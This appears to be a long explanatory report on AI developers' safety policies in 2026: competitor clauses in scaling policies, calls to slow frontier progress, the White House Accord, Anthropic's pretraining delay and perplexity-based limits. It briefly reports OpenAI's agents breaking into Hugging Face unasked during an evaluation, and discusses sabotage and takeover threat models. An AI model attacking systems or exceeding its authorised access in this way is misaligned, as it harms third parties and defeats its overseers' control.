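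Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start, and Williams and Freund trace its wording through the versions. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency." Its example was a clearly bad actor advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely, where AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in that case it would put serious effort into persuading the US government to act. The wider exception closely resembled the clause OpenAI adopted six months later, but it was in a footnote and few people noticed it.

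Anthropic has also loosened requirements for reasons that, by its own account, had nothing to do with rivals, so a looser policy is not by itself a sign of competitive pressure. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) reports in its log of policy changes that it had finished the latest round three days late and thought the short interval led to rushed work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's filters and that a few disloyal employees would hardly affect it.

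### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the language that had implied a pause. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which all developers would gain by acting together but each would lose by acting alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen," but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

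Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

| Ability that sets the threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve current protections, including filters and access controls | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
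| Helping well-resourced teams to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend the same protections to the likeliest routes and advise policymakers | The same argument, to a standard that holds against well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage by an AI system with access to sensitive assets | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
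| Automating the work of top research teams | Security research, full logs of AI development, tests of model behavior and externally reviewed reports | Strong arguments covering users, thieves, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The gap is widest in the protection of model weights. Level 4 on the security scale defined by the research organization RAND would protect weights against theft by state-level attackers. Williams and Freund point out that this level was a standard for Anthropic under its old policy and is now only a recommendation to the industry. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, thinks the next level up is not currently possible.

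Even the level of security Anthropic recommends depends on other developers. Anthropic says a company should be secure against the strongest plausible attacker who is outside a credible safety regime, but companies inside the regime don't need to defend against theft by each other. A wider agreement would therefore make security cheaper for everyone who joined it. Without one, Anthropic recommends the most expensive protection but doesn't promise to provide it.

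In the rewrite, Anthropic withdrew promises about stronger models that it had not yet had to carry out, but it did not weaken any protection already in place.

### Duties that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its old exception with three commitments that depend on competitors. One applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has "a significant lead."

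Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can. Finally, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

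Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, sets a very high bar for "highly capable." A model reaches it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic would also consider the bar met if AI progress became twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automated research plausibly explained much of the increase. In July 2026 the company clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The policy does not define "significant lead," whether in months or in test scores.

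None of the three commitments requires Anthropic to delay when it is in a close race with a careless rival, because it then has no lead and not all its rivals are careful. One developer with poor safeguards removes Anthropic's duty to match the others, however good their safeguards are. With the leading vendors as close as they were at the end of 2026, a promise to delay would matter most in this situation.

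Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently with version 3.4, which took effect on July 8 and was still the newest version listed on its website on December 2 (Anthropic, 2026). The triggers and duties for the three commitments have not changed since February. In April the company added that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This clarification created no duty, but on November 30 *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused general release of new advanced models.

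### Reports and goals in place of a pause

To compensate for the weaker promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskier internal ones. In each report, it must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

If Anthropic considers the risk from AI across the industry high and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own models add little to it, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it gains by continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of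 the policy decide.

These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as an excuse, because it has to put the excuse in writing and persuade two more bodies to accept it. But the company redacts the public version, and outside review is required only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model, or when the trust asks for it. Williams and Freund compare most of the arrangement to Anthropic "grading its own homework." They still count the reports as progress, since no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

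The other addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments," though it says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. The early record is fairly good. One goal was to automate the search for ways around the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons, and to do at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined. Anthropic reports in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. It set the target and judged the result itself, so this is better evidence that Anthropic uses the Roadmap to direct its work than that the filters are now strong enough.

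### A rival ships without safeguards

Suppose a competitor releases an unfiltered model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models with the same ability behind filters that sometimes block legitimate biologists. Both companies would win customers by loosening their filters.

OpenAI would first have to confirm the facts, which is easy if anyone can buy or download the rival's model. It could run its own biology tests on the model and check whether it answers dangerous requests. It would then have to judge how looser filters would affect overall risk. Suppose 100 people a year try to get help with a weapon from OpenAI's model. The present filter stops 90 of them, and a looser one would stop 60. Anyone OpenAI refuses can try the rival's model, which helps everyone.

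Suppose 100 would-be attackers ask OpenAI's model for help, and a strict filter blocks 90 of them while a loose one blocks 60. If 90% of those blocked switch to a competitor that helps them, 91 attackers get help under the strict filter and 94 under the loose one, a difference OpenAI could plausibly call small. If only half switch, the figures are 55 and 70, which is much harder to dismiss. The effect of loosening the filter therefore depends on how many blocked attackers would go elsewhere, and OpenAI would have to guess that number while under commercial pressure.

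The remaining conditions would not restrict OpenAI much. It would have to announce the change, which might bring bad publicity. It would also have to stay more protective than a rival that stops no attackers, and a filter that caught 10 attackers in 100 would meet this condition.

Anthropic's current policy would not let it follow a competitor in loosening safeguards at this threshold. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its filters and access controls whatever others do, so it would have to change the policy before it could loosen them. For this danger, the commitment is firmer than in the October 2024 version, which would have given Anthropic grounds to lower its safeguards if a rival lacked equivalent ones.

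The result reverses for a more advanced ability. Suppose the rival poorly guards the weights of a model that can replace its research staff, and OpenAI and Anthropic are each about to have a similar model. Under OpenAI's framework, such a model would be Critical, and OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. It could use the competitor clause to lower that standard, but only on the same four conditions. Anthropic would have no lead, not all of its rivals would be careful, and it would have nothing to learn from the careless one, so it could go ahead, provided that it carried out its own plan, compared itself with its rivals in a Risk Report and got the approvals for that report.

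| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the clause | A rival's dangerous model without comparable safeguards | A clear lead, careful rivals or a better safeguard at similar cost |
| Effect | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Anthropic must do more, and in some cases delay |
| Who judges | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What it must disclose | The adjustment, with evidence that it is still more protective | In a Risk Report, how it compares with rivals, if it relies on that comparison |
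| What floor remains | Anything more protective than the rival | Its own plan, including current protections against chemical and biological weapons |
| If the facts are unclear | Safeguards stay where they are | No duty to delay |

Facts about rivals are usually unclear, and that uncertainty therefore favors caution at OpenAI and speed at Anthropic. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

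The two texts would also have different effects if every vendor adopted them. Under OpenAI's clause, all vendors would start with strong safeguards, but once one developer failed to match them, the others could lower theirs to just above its level. That developer need not be a leader, because OpenAI's High thresholds are fixed and an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier can cross them. Users can also remove any refusals its developer built in. Under Anthropic's text, vendors would face the coordination problem in the middle band of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Each would have to stay careful if all were careful, but none would have to start if none were.

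### Arguments over conditional promises

Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's rewrite mainly on grounds of honesty. In their account, once the company believed it could not meet its old standards alone, it could have kept the promise and paused, which meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer that it drop the promise and explain why. Their worry about temptation applies equally to OpenAI, whose clause requires the company to make that same argument.

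The case for conditional commitments also rests on the claim that a careful company can do more good when it leads the field. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice afterward. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that it works better for the leading company, but he concedes that it still works to some extent for the others and that being ahead "also accelerates the field." The evidence is one executive's account of his own company's hiring. Even if the account is accurate, it suggests that a company that slowed down would lose only some of its influence.

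Williams and Freund argue that a pause would also have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have prompted others to address the shared problem. They do not expect a report that finds the risk too high and defends the release anyway to have the same effect. They were less troubled by the loss of that effect than other critics were, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

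The reasoning about shared risk is sound for some dangers but weak for others. One company's strict filter achieves less when an attacker can take a refused request to another vendor. But an escaped AI agent does damage regardless of what other companies do. If OpenAI's agents and a rival's each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 10%. If OpenAI cut its own figure to 1%, the total would fall to about 6%, even if the rival changed nothing. OpenAI's clause covers safeguards against both malicious users and misaligned models, although a rival's carelessness is a much worse reason to lower the safeguards against misaligned models.

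The most practical criticism comes from Williams and Freund, who fear that other companies will cite the rewrite to weaken their own promises without adding reports or goals. Each firm could then justify its weaker promises by citing the others'. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for other companies, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain ability. Such promises would put a company at little disadvantage in a race. They add that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation than Anthropic had done by then.

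### Competition as a cause of the rewrite

Anthropic's revision is the clearest case so far of a vendor weakening a written safety promise and naming competition as the reason. The admission is somewhat more credible because it is unflattering. By its own account, though, Anthropic acted on a forecast of how competitors would behave, not because it had paused and a careless rival had overtaken it.

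Anthropic also faced pressure from a threshold in its old policy. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. In its log for February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its newest model did not cross that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

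A company with no competitors might also have wanted to escape a duty that was vague and about to become burdensome. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic itself gave a related reason, that the burdensome consequences of declaring that a model had crossed a threshold gave it an incentive not to do so. Competition very likely made the old promise harder to keep, because any delay would have helped close rivals. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic would have kept the promise without competitors.

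## The calls to slow down in autumn 2026 and what the firms then did

On September 12, 2026, leaders at four companies that compete to build the most capable AI models said, within nine hours of each other, that the industry should slow down. By early December, one of the four, Anthropic, had delayed a training run. In the meantime, rivals had signed an agreement with the White House, released new flagship models and raised huge sums of money. The companies' conduct over these three months gives some idea of how much weight to give executives' support for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up.

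### Positions before September

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had thought earlier calls for a slowdown premature. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In January 2026 he still thought the right place to start was a law requiring frontier companies to disclose their safety practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

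Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had gone further that same month, telling an interviewer he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Sam Altman of OpenAI had written in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit growth in the computing power used for new models. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, had pointedly stayed out of industry-wide calls for a slowdown. But Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked for a six-month pause, and then launched xAI a few months later.

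So all three already knew the idea of slowing down together. In September they applied it to the models they were building.

The companies had been under pressure from their own staff. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement whose title phrase Amodei borrowed. The signatories wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. An employee could sign the statement without wanting to slow down yet, since it asked for the means to do so.

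### Amodei's essay and its endorsements

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, where a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar flaws could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

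His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
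- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, admitting embedded evaluators. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any pacing commitment. They could tell outsiders how fast a company is moving, but admitting them doesn't slow the company down. He also stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

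According to Berkowitz's timeline, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. on the US East Coast. About an hour later Musk quoted it and wrote, "Dario is right." At 12:30 Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis replied at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct and that the details needed working through. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) adds that Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented.

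In the statements Berkowitz quotes, Musk, Altman and Hassabis did not say when they would slow down or to what speed, and they did not promise to give evaluators access. Hassabis also had less authority than the other two to commit his company, because he chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent, while Sundar Pichai runs Google.

The most concrete news of the day came from Altman, who said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. He said this in a Fortune interview on the Friday, the day before Amodei's essay came out, so it was not a reply to the essay. The two reached the public together, though, and many readers will have taken them as one event.

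### A dare to slow down alone

That night David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they refused, he wrote in a post that Berkowitz quotes, their statements would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favor. The challenge was fair, because a company that believes its own warnings can delay its next training run without a law requiring it.

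The companies respond that a slowdown by one firm mostly lets the others take the lead. Amodei wrote that his second step required coordination across the industry and promised that a coordinated slowdown would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Some forms of coordination also carry legal risk, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on.

He argued that even a joint slowdown by democracies would let Chinese projects pull ahead if it exceeded the democracies' lead over China. He hoped that pacing might provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities, but in his November essay he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On his own figures, American companies could not gain that much time by agreeing among themselves. They would need a deal with China, or export controls that lengthened the American lead.

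The need for joint action is a good reason for one company not to stop for a year, but a much weaker reason not to delay by a few weeks. Anthropic did delay by a few weeks in November.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the leaders as Amodei, Pichai, Musk, Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord's name sounds more ambitious than its contents because, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

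The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
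2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The inclusion of training matters, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before any release, during an internal evaluation.

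The accord has no penalties, creates no new regulatory requirements, and places no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. The signatories accepted that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense, while Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Huang, who had dissented from the call to slow down, could sign alongside Amodei because the accord did not commit either of them to doing so.

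Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start." Sacks declared on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two weeks earlier he had told them to slow down to prove they were sincere, but the agreement he now welcomed let them continue at the same pace.

OpenAI held its annual developer conference on the same day and announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a personal assistant. Basu adds that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

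The accord later gained some substance. Trump formed a Super Intelligence Force the week after meeting the executives, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies agreed on with this task force on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

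These commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet every deadline they do set by hiring people and holding a meeting. Still, a shared date removes one competitive worry, since no company has to be the only one opening its controls to an auditor.

### Anthropic's prospectus and share offering

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares throughout this period. A draft of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, leaked in late September, and the public filing followed on October 26. Basu, citing Reuters, reports that the draft laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of existential risks from the technology. A company can believe both, but its managers will face pressure for the next model from investors who pay for the growth, even though the risks are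 a reason to take longer over it.

Fortune's October 2026 account of the share structure suggests that those investors have little voting power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and a single share that the seven founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Outside shareholders therefore cannot vote down a decision to slow development. They can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

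Anthropic's contracts may constrain it more than its shareholders do. It has committed to buy enormous amounts of computing power, and suppliers generally expect payment whether or not the customer has a new model to sell, so a long delay by Anthropic alone would cut its income more than its costs. If every competitor delayed too, Anthropic would still owe the money, but fewer customers would have a reason to leave.

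*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the offering took place on November 19 and raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2. So Anthropic, which had called for slower progress, kept advancing the frontier for the first two months after Amodei's essay.

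### What Anthropic delayed

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, this time announcing measures that required some sacrifice from Anthropic. The most important was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, uses much of the computing power. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei says the company needed the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment. He says that no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

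Parekh lists the other steps:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams may use it immediately.
- General releases of new frontier models stop until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests.
- More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people in capability research, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards. Dozens had already moved.
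- Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

By then it had also begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei had promised in September.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American firms are rarely more than a few months apart. This is reasonable, since six weeks is about a third of the best closed models' average lead over open-weight ones in 2026. Anthropic's policy did not require the delay.

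Anthropic may also have given up less than it seems. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's existing models stayed on sale. Fable 5.2 was three weeks old and at the top of the rankings. A pretraining delay affects sales only months later, and the company may make up some of the time if the next stages go quickly. Parekh reports that Amodei describes the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Outsiders also cannot independently confirm that pretraining would otherwise have begun in November, although embedded evaluators could check the company's plans if it let them.

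Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, to $98.85, according to Parekh, who cites Reuters. The week before, they had fallen below their offering price of $83. The rise is at least one counterexample to executives' fear that any slowdown will sink the share price. But one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-run cost of a delay, and the price may have moved for other reasons.

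Critics of Anthropic's wider strategy were not satisfied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that the company pulls its rivals into a race toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) while also pulling them toward better safety practices. He considers those practices still badly inadequate, so he thinks the improvement does not make up for the race. He adds that Anthropic could have the same good influence on its rivals from second place.

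### A shared limit on capability

Amodei's second essay also proposed a law. Ortutay quotes him as wanting to block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed a similar limit that the companies would agree among themselves. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) describes their plan. The companies would limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing that limit and moving to the next. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

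Such an agreement needs a measure of capability that all the companies accept. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the ones that actually came next, then

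perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose the passage has three words and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar any company's model from going below a set perplexity until the company has shown that its safeguards are good enough.

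Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it is a single number, takes little computation to measure, and tends to fall steadily as developers put more data and computing power into pretraining. Companies could therefore forecast when they would reach a limit and prepare the safeguards in time.

Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as fixing a program. This can make the model much better at programming or hacking while hardly changing its ability to predict ordinary text.

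Kaplan's last objection is the most serious, because it concerns companies that follow the rule honestly. If two companies' models both sat exactly at the floor, neither company would be allowed to improve its pretraining further, so they would compete harder on reinforcement learning, using their spare computing power. Both models would become more dangerous while the agreed number stayed the same. A workable agreement would probably need several measures, including direct tests of dangerous abilities, and every added measure gives the parties more to argue about.

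Even so, the exchange moved the discussion forward. In September the companies had agreed on a direction without defining "slow". By December two of the closest rivals were arguing about which quantity to limit, and one had shown the other some of its figures. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this kind of visibility makes it safer for a firm to hold back.

### Statements and actions compared

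The table sets what the companies said beside what they did at about the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Statement or agreement | Action |
|---|---|---|
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower progress | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators |
| September 12 | Altman agrees on the need to pace | OpenAI rules out a public share offering in 2026, in an interview from the day before |
| September 12 | Musk and Hassabis endorse the essay | Neither message includes a specific measure |
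| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | OpenAI launches new products and reportedly seeks at least $30 billion |
| October 26 | Anthropic's prospectus includes a warning of existential risk | Anthropic files publicly to sell shares |
| November 9 | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November | | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 19 | | Anthropic raises $81 billion |
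| November 30 | Amodei proposes a law on pacing | Anthropic delays pretraining, pauses general releases of new frontier models and moves staff to safety work |
| November 30 | Altman and Brockman propose shared limits | OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra earlier in the month |
| December 3 | The accord's signatories agree on deadlines | The first actions fall due on December 31 |
| December 4 | Kaplan criticizes perplexity as a limit | Anthropic publishes its perplexity figures |

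Firms were much quicker to make statements than to act. Altman endorsed the essay after two and a half hours, while Anthropic took eleven weeks to announce a delay of its own. Some of that gap is understandable, since a company needs time to decide which work to stop and which staff to move. But OpenAI and Anthropic both released their strongest public models during those weeks, and each release gave the other company a reason not to wait.

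### Why the positions changed

Berkowitz notes that the essay appeared 51 days before the midterm elections, when legislators were begging the House speaker to keep members in session to act on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause. He suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The accord fits this account well, because the companies ended up policing themselves.

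The idea that Anthropic only wanted to get past the vote fits its later behavior less well, because four weeks after the election it asked for testers with the power to block its internal training as well as its releases. But the threat of regulation remained. Parekh describes the election as a "blue wave" for the Democrats, and Anthropic may have expected a law and wanted to help write it.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial rivalry can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing its share offering when it asked everyone to slow down. A leader gains more than a follower from a rule that holds all firms to the same pace. These incentives could explain the September essay quite well, but they do not explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind by Karpf's account, agreed so quickly.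 Nor do they fit the delay, which Anthropic announced eleven days after it had collected $81 billion from the offering. An announcement meant to help sell shares would have been more useful before the sale.

OpenAI's decision not to go public is also ambiguous. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions," and an offering would have added pressure from public investors. But OpenAI was still seeking about as much private money as many large public offerings raise, so the delay did not leave it short of funds to compete.

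The summer's security incidents are a better-supported cause. Amodei names the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons, and the accord's wording on models that hack into other systems closely matches what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The incidents also gave all the companies the same evidence at the same time, which should have made it easier for them to agree on how large the danger was.

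Sincere alarm is harder to test, since an executive who feels it and one who pretends to will write much the same essay. The employees' statement is some evidence of it, because it came in July, before the height of the election season, and most signatories had little to gain from shaping a law, although many presumably own shares in their companies. The transfer of senior capability researchers is better evidence, because it weakens the teams a company needs to stay ahead. However, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the announcement came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. The company may have acted partly to win them back, or to keep employees who shared their doubts.

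The rivals' agreement may itself have made caution easier. Once Altman, Musk and Hassabis had publicly endorsed pacing, they would have found it awkward to attack Anthropic for falling behind. That would have been only a small protection, however, because customers could still leave for a better model. Amodei justified the November delay as a higher standard for his own company and did not claim that anyone else had slowed down.

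The waiting period shows how much competition still constrained Anthropic. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic, acting alone, accepted 14 days. The difference may partly reflect caution about an untested rule, but it is also roughly what one would expect from a company that thinks the longer wait is right and fears being the only one to observe it.

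## How the first firm to act sets the terms for the others

Anthropic was a first mover when it adopted its 14-day waiting period. A first mover is the first firm to release a kind of product, or to accept or refuse a condition, in a market where others must respond. It cannot force its rivals to follow, but they often end up adopting its terms because customers, software developers and governments have got used to them. Both careful and careless practices have spread among AI vendors in this way.

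### Why it pays to ship early

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, explained in 2001 why software markets reward haste. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, he argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. He noted in a later retrospective, *Security Economics*, that people often date the field to the 2001 paper.

Anderson starts from three features of these markets. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. The first copy is expensive to make, and further copies cost almost nothing. Switching to another supplier is expensive for customers. In theory, a supplier's customer base is worth what it would cost all of those customers to switch. If 10,000 companies would each have to spend $20,000 rewriting their software to switch, their business is worth about $200 million to their current supplier.

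Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so speed matters a great deal. Suppose two companies are writing rival operating systems, and one spends an extra six months on security. By the time it ships, developers have written applications for the other system and users have bought that system to run them. Anderson attributes the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" to this pressure. He considers it rational in many such markets, though critics saw it as a moral failing of Bill Gates.

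A platform's owner also has to please outside developers, often more than it has to please users. Strict access controls make applications harder to write, so the owner leaves them out or lets developers bypass them, which leaves users with the security risks. Anderson gives Windows 95 and Windows NT as examples.

Buyers usually can't punish this because they can't see how secure a product is. Anderson uses an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a used-car market has equal numbers of good cars worth $3,000 and bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will pay the average, $2,000. At that price nobody sells a good car, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. A software company that spends more on security has the same problem as the owner of a good car, because buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't see.

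The paper relies on examples and does not measure how much early shipping has weakened security. Its argument also fits chatbots and models less well than shared platforms that outsiders build on, such as standards for connecting models to other software. ChatGPT gives a person much the same answers however many other people use it, and many businesses can switch their software to another model without much trouble. OpenAI had the first hugely popular chatbot, yet Menlo Ventures estimates that it now receives less than a third of what companies spend on API access.

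First movers also have an advantage even without lock-in, because people judge later products against theirs. A chatbot that refuses more questions than ChatGPT looks worse by comparison, even if nobody would have minded the refusals a year earlier.

### ChatGPT and Google's willingness to take risks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview." Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had let only limited groups try it. OpenAI's choice made it normal for a company to give the general public a chatbot that made things up, and to correct its faults as people found them.

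Google reacted within weeks. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022), relaying a New York Times story, described a "code red" over the threat to Google's search business and a massive effort to catch up. In public, Google's executives were still cautious about new AI features.

According to press accounts of an internal presentation in January 2023, Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take when releasing AI. A fast-track process called the Green Lane would push the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner, and development teams would find ways to carry out their own reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on March 21, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

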